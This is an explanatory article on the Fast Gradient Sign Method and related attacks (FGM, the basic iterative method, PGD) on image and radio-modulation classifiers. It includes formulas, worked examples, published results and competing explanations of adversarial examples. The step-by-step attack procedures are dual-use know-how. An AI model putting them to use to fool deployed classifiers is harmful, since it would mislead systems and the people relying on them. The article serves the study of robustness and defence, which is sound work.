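# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and its dependence on the specific input

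## What is an adversarial example, and what does an attacker need to make one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. This change is called the perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which computes a perturbation in a single step from the model's gradient at a specific input. They used it to change a photograph of a panda too faintly to see, and the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. That perturbation was made for that one photograph. Needing the specific input hardly matters to an attacker who has the image on disk, but it is a serious problem for one who wants to disturb a radio signal that has not yet arrived.

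### The model, its loss and two gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, the list has 784 brightness values, one per pixel, and there are ten possible labels. A neural network computes the label through layers of arithmetic, using constants called weights that it learns in training. The last layer produces one score per label. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the largest number.

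The loss measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, the loss on that image is about 0.11; if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Training brings the loss down by adjusting the weights. The gradient with respect to the weights lists, for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes, and the training algorithm moves each weight a little against its entry, many times over, across the whole training set. An attacker turns this around: the weights stay fixed and the input moves. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, write the two problems in the same notation, with θ for the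 weights, x for the input, y for the correct label, f for the network and L for the loss:

- training: choose θ to minimise L(f(θ, x), y)
- attack: choose x* to maximise L(f(θ, x*), y), with x* close to x

The attacker needs the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes this one.

Suppose a toy model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (2, −1) and input (1, 3). The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input, (1, 3), and the gradient with respect to the input is the weights, (2, −1). The second gradient is the same at any input because the model is linear. In a network with several layers, it generally varies from input to input, and so does any perturbation an attacker derives from it.

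### Measuring a small change

A perturbation of a three-pixel image might be (0.3, −0.4, 0). Its maximum norm is its largest entry, ignoring signs, which is 0.4. Its Euclidean norm is its ordinary length, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16 + 0, which is 0.5. The perturbation (0.4, −0.4, 0.4) has the same maximum norm, but its Euclidean norm is about 0.69. An attacker whose only limit is on the maximum norm can therefore use the full allowance, usually written ε (epsilon), in every component at once, as FGSM does.

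Goodfellow and colleagues chose the maximum norm because digital images have limited precision. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation smaller than that in every pixel. In the panda demonstration, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit encoding after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers.

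### The slow search of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name, and they found them by optimisation. Given an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l of their own choosing, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the network labels x + r as l and x + r is still a valid image. For a neural network this is in general too hard to solve exactly. They settled for minimising a sum,

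c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second moves the output towards l, and the constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the perturbation is too small to change the label, and if c is smaller than it needs to be, the label changes but the image is distorted more than necessary. Each image therefore requires several optimisations with different values of c. Each optimisation takes many gradient computations and uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose minimisation algorithm, in a version that keeps the pixels within their allowed range.

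The search succeeded for every image tried, on every network. In the published pictures for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the perturbed photographs look unchanged, but the network labels them all "ostrich". On MNIST, perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced the accuracy of small networks to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%, so the direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size.

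The L-BFGS search was slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) later timed it against FGSM on a laptop. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the search took more than four seconds per image and FGSM took 20 milliseconds. For another network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the search took more than 50 seconds and FGSM took 180 milliseconds. At the MNIST speeds, one pass through the 60,000 training images would take at least nearly three days with the search and twenty minutes with FGSM. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adding adversarial examples to the training data to make networks more robust, which requires new examples as the weights change. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this training had not yet been shown to help on a state-of-the-art benchmark, partly because L-BFGS required so much computation.

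### What the attacker knows

Both methods use a model, an input and a label. An attacker may lack any of them, and each gap has different consequences.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the model's parameters and can run backpropagation on the target network itself. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, though researchers use the term loosely. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, use it for anything from no knowledge of the classifier to limited knowledge. Flowers and colleagues apply it to an attacker who has the entire training dataset and lacks only the network's architecture and weights.

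An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, compute adversarial examples on it, and rely on transfer, meaning that the examples also work against the real target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by splitting the MNIST training set into halves. Adversarial examples made on one network caused an error rate of 26.2% in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network of the same shape trained on the other half. Random noise of similar size caused error rates between 2% and 3%. Enlarging the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1 raised the two transfer error rates to 98% and 43%. Each image kept its own perturbation when it was tested on another network, so the experiment does not show whether a perturbation made for one image works on a different image.

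An attacker who lacks the input cannot use the Fast Gradient Sign Method, even with complete knowledge of the model, because the method uses a gradient computed at that particular input. The alternative is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single perturbation prepared in advance to work on most inputs.

The correct label is used to compute the loss, and it is the easiest of the three to replace. An attacker who can run the model can use its prediction instead, which is the same label whenever the model is right about the original input. A targeted attack doesn't need the correct label, because it lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, as the 2013 search did. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and accepts any mistake, and Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM in this form. Flowers and colleagues call targeted misclassification typically the most difficult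 goal, and list a more modest goal than either, making the model less confident in an answer that stays correct. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues likewise classify attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2025.

### Radio signals as inputs

A radio transmitter sends data by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave, and the scheme it uses is called the modulation. BPSK switches between two phases and carries one bit per symbol. QPSK uses four phases to carry two bits, and QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase to carry four. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme from a short stretch of received signal. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, trained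 a neural network to do this for spectrum sharing, where a radio that can identify nearby emitters can avoid interfering with them. An eavesdropper could also use such a classifier, since knowing the modulation is a step towards recovering the message.

The classifier's input consists of I/Q samples. For each sample, the receiver records two numbers, the in-phase and quadrature components, which are the projections of the wave onto a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency. Together they determine the wave's amplitude and phase at that moment. An attacker can treat these numbers like pixels, because the loss has a gradient with respect to them. The perturbation is a second signal added to the first. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterpart to the panda example, in which a classifier labels a QPSK signal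 with a small perturbation added as 16-QAM (also written QAM16).

Nobody looks at I/Q samples, however, so "too faint to see" needs a substitute. Radio engineers compare powers, usually in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 dB, 100 is 20 dB, equal powers are 0 dB and one tenth is −10 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the standard measure of how clean a reception is. Sadeghi and Larsson added the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR). As ratios, PNR = PSR × SNR, and because logarithms turn products into sums,

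PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB].

Suppose the signal has a power of 100 units, the noise 10 and the perturbation 1. Then the SNR is 10 dB, the PSR is −20 dB and the PNR is −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the power of the receiver's noise. Sadeghi and Larsson count a perturbation as more or less imperceptible when its power is no greater than that of the noise, which means a PNR of 0 dB or below. Whether a given PSR meets this condition depends on the SNR. At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation has the same power as the noise when the SNR is 10 dB, and about six times the noise's power when the SNR is 18 dB.

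A signal's power is proportional to the square of its Euclidean norm, so that norm is the natural one for radio. A perturbation with a tenth of the signal's norm has a hundredth of its power, which is a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 dB. Flowers and colleagues use the inverse ratio, signal over perturbation, so their 20 dB corresponds to Sadeghi and Larsson's −20 dB.

### RML2016.10a and VT-CNN2

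Both of these radio studies use a public dataset, RML2016.10a, and the design of its accompanying small network, VT-CNN2. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, produced the signals in software. The digital signals carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all bits are equally likely, and the analog signals carry an episode of the podcast *Serial*. A simulated channel then adds drifting clocks, frequency offsets, fading, echoes and noise.

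The resulting dataset has 220,000 samples, an average of 1,000 for each combination of 11 modulations (eight digital and three analog) and 20 SNR levels (−20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB). Each sample is a window of 128 I/Q pairs, or 256 numbers, scaled to unit energy. A sample lasts about 128 microseconds at roughly a million pairs per second, the rate O'Shea and colleagues assumed for windows of the same length.

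VT-CNN2 has four layers. The first is convolutional, meaning it slides short filters along the window. Its 256 filters treat the I and Q series separately. The second, also convolutional, has 80 filters that combine the two series. The third is a fully connected layer of 256 neurons, and the output layer produces one score for each of the 11 modulations. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, so the gradients described above apply unchanged.

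The network makes many mistakes even without an attacker. O'Shea and colleagues reported 87.4% accuracy in 2016, but DeepSig, which distributes the data, lists an earlier dataset, 2016.04C, as the one used in that paper. O'Shea and West had not tuned VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a when they released the two together. Some of the errors in the 2016 paper look unavoidable. An 8PSK window may contain only phases that QPSK also uses, and two of the analog modulations reduce to a bare carrier during a pause in speech. Noise causes many more errors, and accuracy is around 50% at an SNR of −6 dB. An error rate under attack is informative only when compared with the error rate on unmodified signals at the same SNR.

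Neither the data nor the network represents a modern receiver. *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Modulation Classification* (2017) already reported a design about 13.5% more accurate than the original convolutional network. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues judged the existing datasets too uniform to show how a classifier would perform in the real world. They built a dataset of five million samples in 53 classes, but it is also synthetic. DeepSig now offers its old datasets for "historical and educational usage" and recommends real recordings for new work.

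## How does FGSM turn a gradient into a perturbation?

FGSM approximates the loss near the input as a linear function and takes the step that increases this function the most while changing each component by at most ε. Because of this approximation, the method needs only one gradient, but it can fail when the approximation is inaccurate.

### From the gradient to its sign

Let g, with entries g₁ to gₙ, be the gradient of the loss L(x, y) with respect to the input x, where y is the correct label. For a small perturbation r, the first-order Taylor approximation is

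L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ.

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while every rᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Each term contains only its own rᵢ, and the limit on one component doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker can treat every component separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is rᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is rᵢ = −ε. If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference to the approximation, and the sign function returns 0. The result is

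r = ε·sign(g), with a predicted rise in loss of ε·(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Goodfellow and colleagues published this formula. The sizes of the gradient's entries affect the predicted rise in the loss but not the perturbation, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one.

### The algorithm

1. Forward pass: run the model on x.
2. Loss: compute the loss for the correct label or, failing that, for the model's prediction.
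3. Backward pass: run backpropagation all the way to the input to obtain g.
4. Sign: replace each entry of g with −1, 0 or +1.
5. Scale: multiply by ε.
6. Add: add the result to x.
7. Clip: move any value outside the valid range, such as a pixel below 0 or above 1, back to the nearest valid value.

The published formula gives only the perturbation and does not include clipping the perturbed image to the valid pixel range. Clipping can matter a good deal on MNIST, where most background pixels are already 0, so those with a negative gradient do not change. The clipped perturbation still maximizes the linear approximation of the loss within both limits, because the valid range, like ε, limits each pixel separately.

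In the panda demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that GoogLeNet classified the original photograph as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one as "gibbon" with 99.3%. The network classified the pattern of signs alone as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern did not produce the "gibbon" label on its own.

The targeted version steps downhill on the loss for a chosen wrong label t:

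x* = x − ε·sign(gradient of L(x, t) with respect to x).

Goodfellow and colleagues took a step of this kind from random noise to produce images that a CIFAR-10 network would confidently assign to a chosen class. One step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They describe the step in the text as ε times the gradient of the class probability, but in the picture's caption they call it a gradient sign step. Noise has no correct class, so these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and the success rates do not measure how easily one step makes a network assign a real photograph to a chosen class.

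### A worked example

Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1.5x₄ and returns "positive" when the score is above zero. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5). The input is x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1), the correct class is positive, and ε is 0.2. The original score is

1 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.85,

so the classifier is right. The loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient of the loss points against the weights and its signs are (−1, +1, −1, +1). FGSM adds (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2), which gives x* = (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3). The new score is

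0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.15,

and the classifier now returns "negative". The score has fallen by exactly 1, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 5.

The attacker could instead have moved along the gradient, changing each component in proportion to its weight. The FGSM perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.4, and a step of that length along the gradient lowers the score more than FGSM does, to about −0.245. But it changes the first component by 0.292 and the fourth by 0.219, both over the limit of 0.2. The attack fails if the attacker shrinks the step to stay within that limit.

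| Step | Perturbation | Largest change | Euclidean length | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| Along the gradient, same length | (−0.292, 0.146, −0.073, 0.219) | 0.292 | 0.4 | −0.245 |
| Along the gradient, shrunk to fit ε | (−0.2, 0.1, −0.05, 0.15) | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.10 |

### The fast gradient method

Which step is best depends on what the attacker has to economise on. Under a per-component limit, leaving any component below its allowance wastes part of the budget. Under a limit on Euclidean length, every change draws on one shared budget, and the attacker does better to spend more of it on the components with large gradients. The best perturbation of length ε₂ then points along the gradient:

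r = ε₂·g / ‖g‖₂, with a predicted rise in loss of ε₂·‖g‖₂,

where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of g. This is the fast gradient method (FGM). Since a limit on a radio signal's power is a limit on its Euclidean length, FGM is the natural single-step attack for radio.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, to first order, an attack of size ε in a given norm raises the loss by ε times the gradient's dual norm. FGSM and FGM are both cases of this rule. FGSM uses the maximum norm, whose dual is the sum of absolute values, and FGM uses the Euclidean norm, which is its own dual.

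Using the sign makes FGSM moderately less effective than FGM under a power limit. In the example, FGSM lowers the score by 1 and FGM by 1.095 at equal power. If a long gradient's entries followed a bell curve around zero, the sign step would achieve about 80% of FGM's predicted rise and would need about 2 dB more power to match it. The gap is larger when a few components carry most of the gradient, because FGSM puts equal power into every component.

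Some researchers prefer the gradient direction for images too. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the maximum norm gives the same size to a change of ε in one corner pixel and a change of ε across the whole picture, although a person would see these very differently. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the scaled gradient, for training on adversarial examples. The sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which prevents the training algorithm from accounting for how the attack will shift as the weights change. The scaled gradient avoids this problem, but training with it improved the network much less than training with FGSM did. They suggest this may be because the scaled-gradient examples are easier to resist.

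### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why adversarial examples exist at all. Take a linear score with n components and weights of average size m. A perturbation of ε·sign(w) changes the score by

ε·m·n.

No component changes by more than ε, but the change in the score grows with n, the number of components. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, a single pixel shifts the score by 0.005, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit together shift it by 3.92.

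Random noise of the same size has a far weaker effect. If each component moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions to the score mostly cancel. For weights of equal size, their total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε·m·√n, which is 0.14 for the digit. FGSM's shift is √n times this standard deviation, or 28 times for an MNIST digit and 16 times for a radio window of 256 numbers. Training on noise also gives a network little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without this training.

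Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, while earlier researchers had speculated that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. The common ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a network of these units is piecewise linear. Designers choose them because they are easy to train. Even sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, operate mostly in their nearly linear middle range in a well-tuned network.

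Goodfellow and colleagues offered evidence for their linearity explanation beyond the success of the attack. For one image of a 4, they tracked the network's ten scores as ε varied along the FGSM direction. The scores were piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. They also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a high output only near points it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for an ordinary network. Finally, they gave a deep network's adversarial examples to a linear softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The researchers acknowledged that linearity doesn't account for all of the deep network's mistakes.

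### Where the method is exact

For logistic regression, the standard two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. The model computes a score s = w·x + b and converts it into a probability. When the correct class is positive, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which falls as s rises. The perturbation that lowers the score the most therefore raises the loss the most. Because the score is linear in x, the sign of the gradient gives that perturbation for any ε.

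"Exact" refers to the choice of perturbation, because the straight-line approximation still gets wrong how much the loss rises. In the worked example with b = 0, the loss starts at 0.356 and the approximation predicts a rise of 0.299, but the loss actually rises by 0.415 because it curves upwards as the score falls.

FGSM is no longer exact even in a linear model if there are three or more classes. The loss depends on several scores, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every class. In a deep network, the gradient also changes between x and x + r as ReLU units switch on and off. If the gradient's entry for a pixel changes sign halfway, the second half of that pixel's change works against the attack. The error tends to grow with ε, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

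Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how much of a network's vulnerability the linear approximation explains. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step attack. The average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly across all the training methods. Penalising large gradients during training protected the networks about as well as training on adversarial examples did, even against PGD. Their conclusion that first-order effects dominate is well supported for the perturbations they used, which were 0.5% of the pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues used perturbations of 25% of the range on MNIST, and the network's curvature can matter much more at that size.

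### The dispute over dimension

Tanay and Griffin call the linear explanation unconvincing. Their first objection is that it accounts for the change in the score but not the score itself. The original score w·x is also a sum of n terms, so if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image grows, the score grows in proportion to n too, and the perturbation's relative effect stays constant.

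They checked this with a linear support vector machine that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. At 28 × 28 pixels, a perturbation of length 4.6 along the gradient made the classifier wrong on 99% of the test digits. At 200 × 200 pixels, the same error rate required a length of 31. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels made the classifier no easier to fool.

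Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate differently. Designers usually set a network's initial weights in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. Substituting this weight size for m in ε·m·n gives growth with √n instead of n. They proved this result for a broad class of untrained networks. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, the gradients of trained networks also grew with √n, and the networks became more vulnerable.

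Differences in the weights can explain why these two enlargement experiments seem to conflict. The weights of Tanay and Griffin's classifier resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. Because they line up with the digits, the original score grows as fast as the perturbation's effect as the images are enlarged. When the weights are mostly unrelated to the image, the terms of the original score mostly cancel, as random noise does, and the perturbation's effect grows faster than the score. Training can move a network towards the first case. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the dependence on image size disappeared with strong enough PGD training. High dimension therefore makes an attack easier only for some weights.

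### Boundary tilting

A second objection is that linear behaviour is not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images whose left half is noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs learns to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half equally. It has no adversarial examples, because an attacker has to lighten the black half past mid-grey to change its answer, which a person would also notice.

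Their own explanation starts from the fact that real data fill only a thin part of the input space. In a simple example, two groups of points lie far apart horizontally and have almost no vertical spread. A vertical boundary between them classifies every point correctly, and so does one tilted until it is almost horizontal. But the tilted boundary passes close above or below many of the points, so a small vertical push carries them across. In one calculation, the vertical variance is a millionth of the horizontal variance. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points, so ordinary test accuracy would hardly reveal the tilt.

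Tanay and Griffin trace strong tilting to overfitting and show that stronger regularisation, which discourages extreme weights, reduces it. Their mathematics covers linear classifiers, and they extend it to deep networks by analogy. Their objection doesn't change FGSM's computation, since a tilted flat boundary still has a gradient that points across it. It does add the condition that the weights must respond strongly to directions in which the data barely vary.

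### Predictive but non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the data. It defines a feature as any function of the input that correlates with the label. Some features are non-robust, meaning that a small perturbation can reverse the correlation. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using them.

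Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 training images. They chose a target class for each image, perturbed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with the target. A picture that a person would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the targets at random. It was 43.7% when they gave every class a fixed wrong target, so that the features a person would recognise were consistently paired with the wrong label. Training on the original data gave 95.3%. Since guessing would give only 10%, the perturbations must have carried real information about the target classes.

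The linear explanation doesn't predict this. It describes how small changes add up for any set of weights, but not why the resulting pattern should help another network recognise real cats. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, observe that non-robust features do not in themselves rule out approximate linearity. A network could detect such features through nearly linear sums, in which case both accounts would be true of it.

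Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They attacked one network and tested the resulting examples on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If an example had little effect on those four, they counted it as an "adversarial bug", caused by a flaw specific to the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful examples at small perturbations, while non-robust features dominated at larger ones. The bug count would mislead if networks with different starting weights learned different features. The study used PGD, so the proportions for FGSM may differ.

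### What remains of the linear explanation

Researchers have not agreed on the cause. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists further candidates, including the idea that training stops moving the decision boundary away from images once the network classifies them correctly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus. They propose that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can change many of them slightly to produce a large false response in another. They could control the overlap directly only in toy models. Their explanation also relies on many small contributions adding up, but across features inside the network instead of pixels.

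Mathematicians have since proved a version of that adding-up, which is the part of Goodfellow and colleagues' account that has lasted. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with random weights and inputs of length √n. With high probability, the output and the gradient both have a size of around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √n. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to reverse the sign of the output, and the step's length relative to the input shrinks like 1/√n. Montanari and Wu extended the result to networks of any width and to several layers. They also showed that the network needs to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction the attack uses, and not in every direction around the input.

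Both proofs apply to untrained networks and to a step along the gradient itself, as in FGM, rather than along its sign. Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white images are a counterexample to the claim that linearity and high dimension are sufficient causes of adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained on one-step adversarial examples become somewhat resistant to one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to attacks that take several steps.

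## How strong is a single gradient step?

A single FGSM step causes many undefended image classifiers to misclassify most of their test images. An attack that takes many small steps causes considerably more errors against the same network with the same ε. The difference is largest for networks trained to resist FGSM.

### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several undefended classifiers. Two were linear models, and the others were maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions of their input.

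| Classifier | Data | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The attack caused the highest error rates in the linear classifiers, as one would expect from a method built on a linear approximation. Before the attack, the logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the digits.

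The MNIST perturbations were large by later standards. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 of 255 brightness levels, while the later CIFAR-10 studies discussed below mostly allow 8. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the size by arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still easily read the perturbed digits. For CIFAR-10, they rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their ε of 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

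They then used FGSM to train networks to resist the attack, a method called adversarial training. At every training step, they computed new FGSM examples from the current weights and minimised the average of the loss on the original images and the loss on the perturbed ones. This reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced error on unmodified digits. A larger maxout network had an error rate of 1.14% without adversarial training and 0.782% with it, averaged over five runs.

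The defended network's confidence in its wrong answers was still high, averaging 81.4%. In a result that looked minor at the time, FGSM examples computed on the original, undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% in the defended one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples computed on the defended network itself. This is surprising because an attacker should do better with the target's own gradient than with another network's.

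### Where one step falls short

A small example shows how much FGSM can lose when the loss surface bends.

Suppose a perturbation has two components, r₁ and r₂, each between −1 and 1, and raises the loss by

r₁ + 0.2r₂ − r₁r₂.

The last term bends the surface. The gradient is (1 − r₂, 0.2 − r₁), which is (1, 0.2) at the start. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a rise of 1.2 there, but the actual rise is only 0.2. The best point in the region is (1, −1), where the loss rises by 1.8. An attacker who takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the gradient each time gets there in six steps:

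| Step | Gradient before the step | Perturbation after the step | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.05) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, −0.3) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.55) | (1, −0.5) | 1.4 |
| 5 | (1.5, −0.8) | (1, −0.75) | 1.6 |
| 6 | (1.75, −0.8) | (1, −1) | 1.8 |

The second component moves in the wrong direction for one step, then reverses. The fifth step would take the first component to 1.25, so the attacker has to clip it to 1.

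### The basic iterative method

This procedure is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016):

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid brightness range.
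5. Repeat from step 2.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" uses a step size α of one brightness level out of 255 and sets the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 16, this gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach its limit.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared FGSM with the basic iterative method on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, using all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest ε tested, 2. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε reached 32, so making ε sixteen times as large gave the attacker almost no further benefit. Accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where the perturbation makes the picture unrecognisable to people too. The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM at every ε below 48.

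In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the same three researchers measured the difference. At ε = 16, FGSM caused an error rate of 65% in an Inception v3 network, and the basic iterative method caused one of 78%. Repetition made a much larger difference for a targeted version, which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Under this attack, the accuracy of ordinary Inception v3 networks was 29.5% after one step and 0.7% after many.

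### Projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used essentially the same iteration and called it projected gradient descent (PGD). "Projected" refers to moving the image back into the allowed region after each step, which under a maximum-norm limit is just clipping. They started from a random point in the region instead of the original image, and for some tests they repeated the attack from several starting points and kept the best result.

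They described attack and defence as a single problem with two levels: choose the weights θ to minimise the average, over the data, of

the maximum of L(θ, x + r, y) over all allowed perturbations r.

FGSM and PGD both approximate the inner maximum. PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum, so Madry et al. ran it from 100,000 random starts on individual images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will find much better perturbations than PGD. The evidence is good for the networks they tried, but it cannot rule out rare, much higher maxima that random starts fail to reach.

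On CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 brightness levels, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives these accuracies for a wide residual network trained in three ways:

| Training data | Unmodified images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The ordinary network still classifies about a third of the images correctly under FGSM, but hardly any under PGD. Testing even the PGD-trained network with FGSM alone would overstate its accuracy under PGD by ten percentage points.

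Mądry and colleagues give another reason to distrust such tests. An earlier defence reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7, but an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier could reach 70% accuracy against an attacker who did this.

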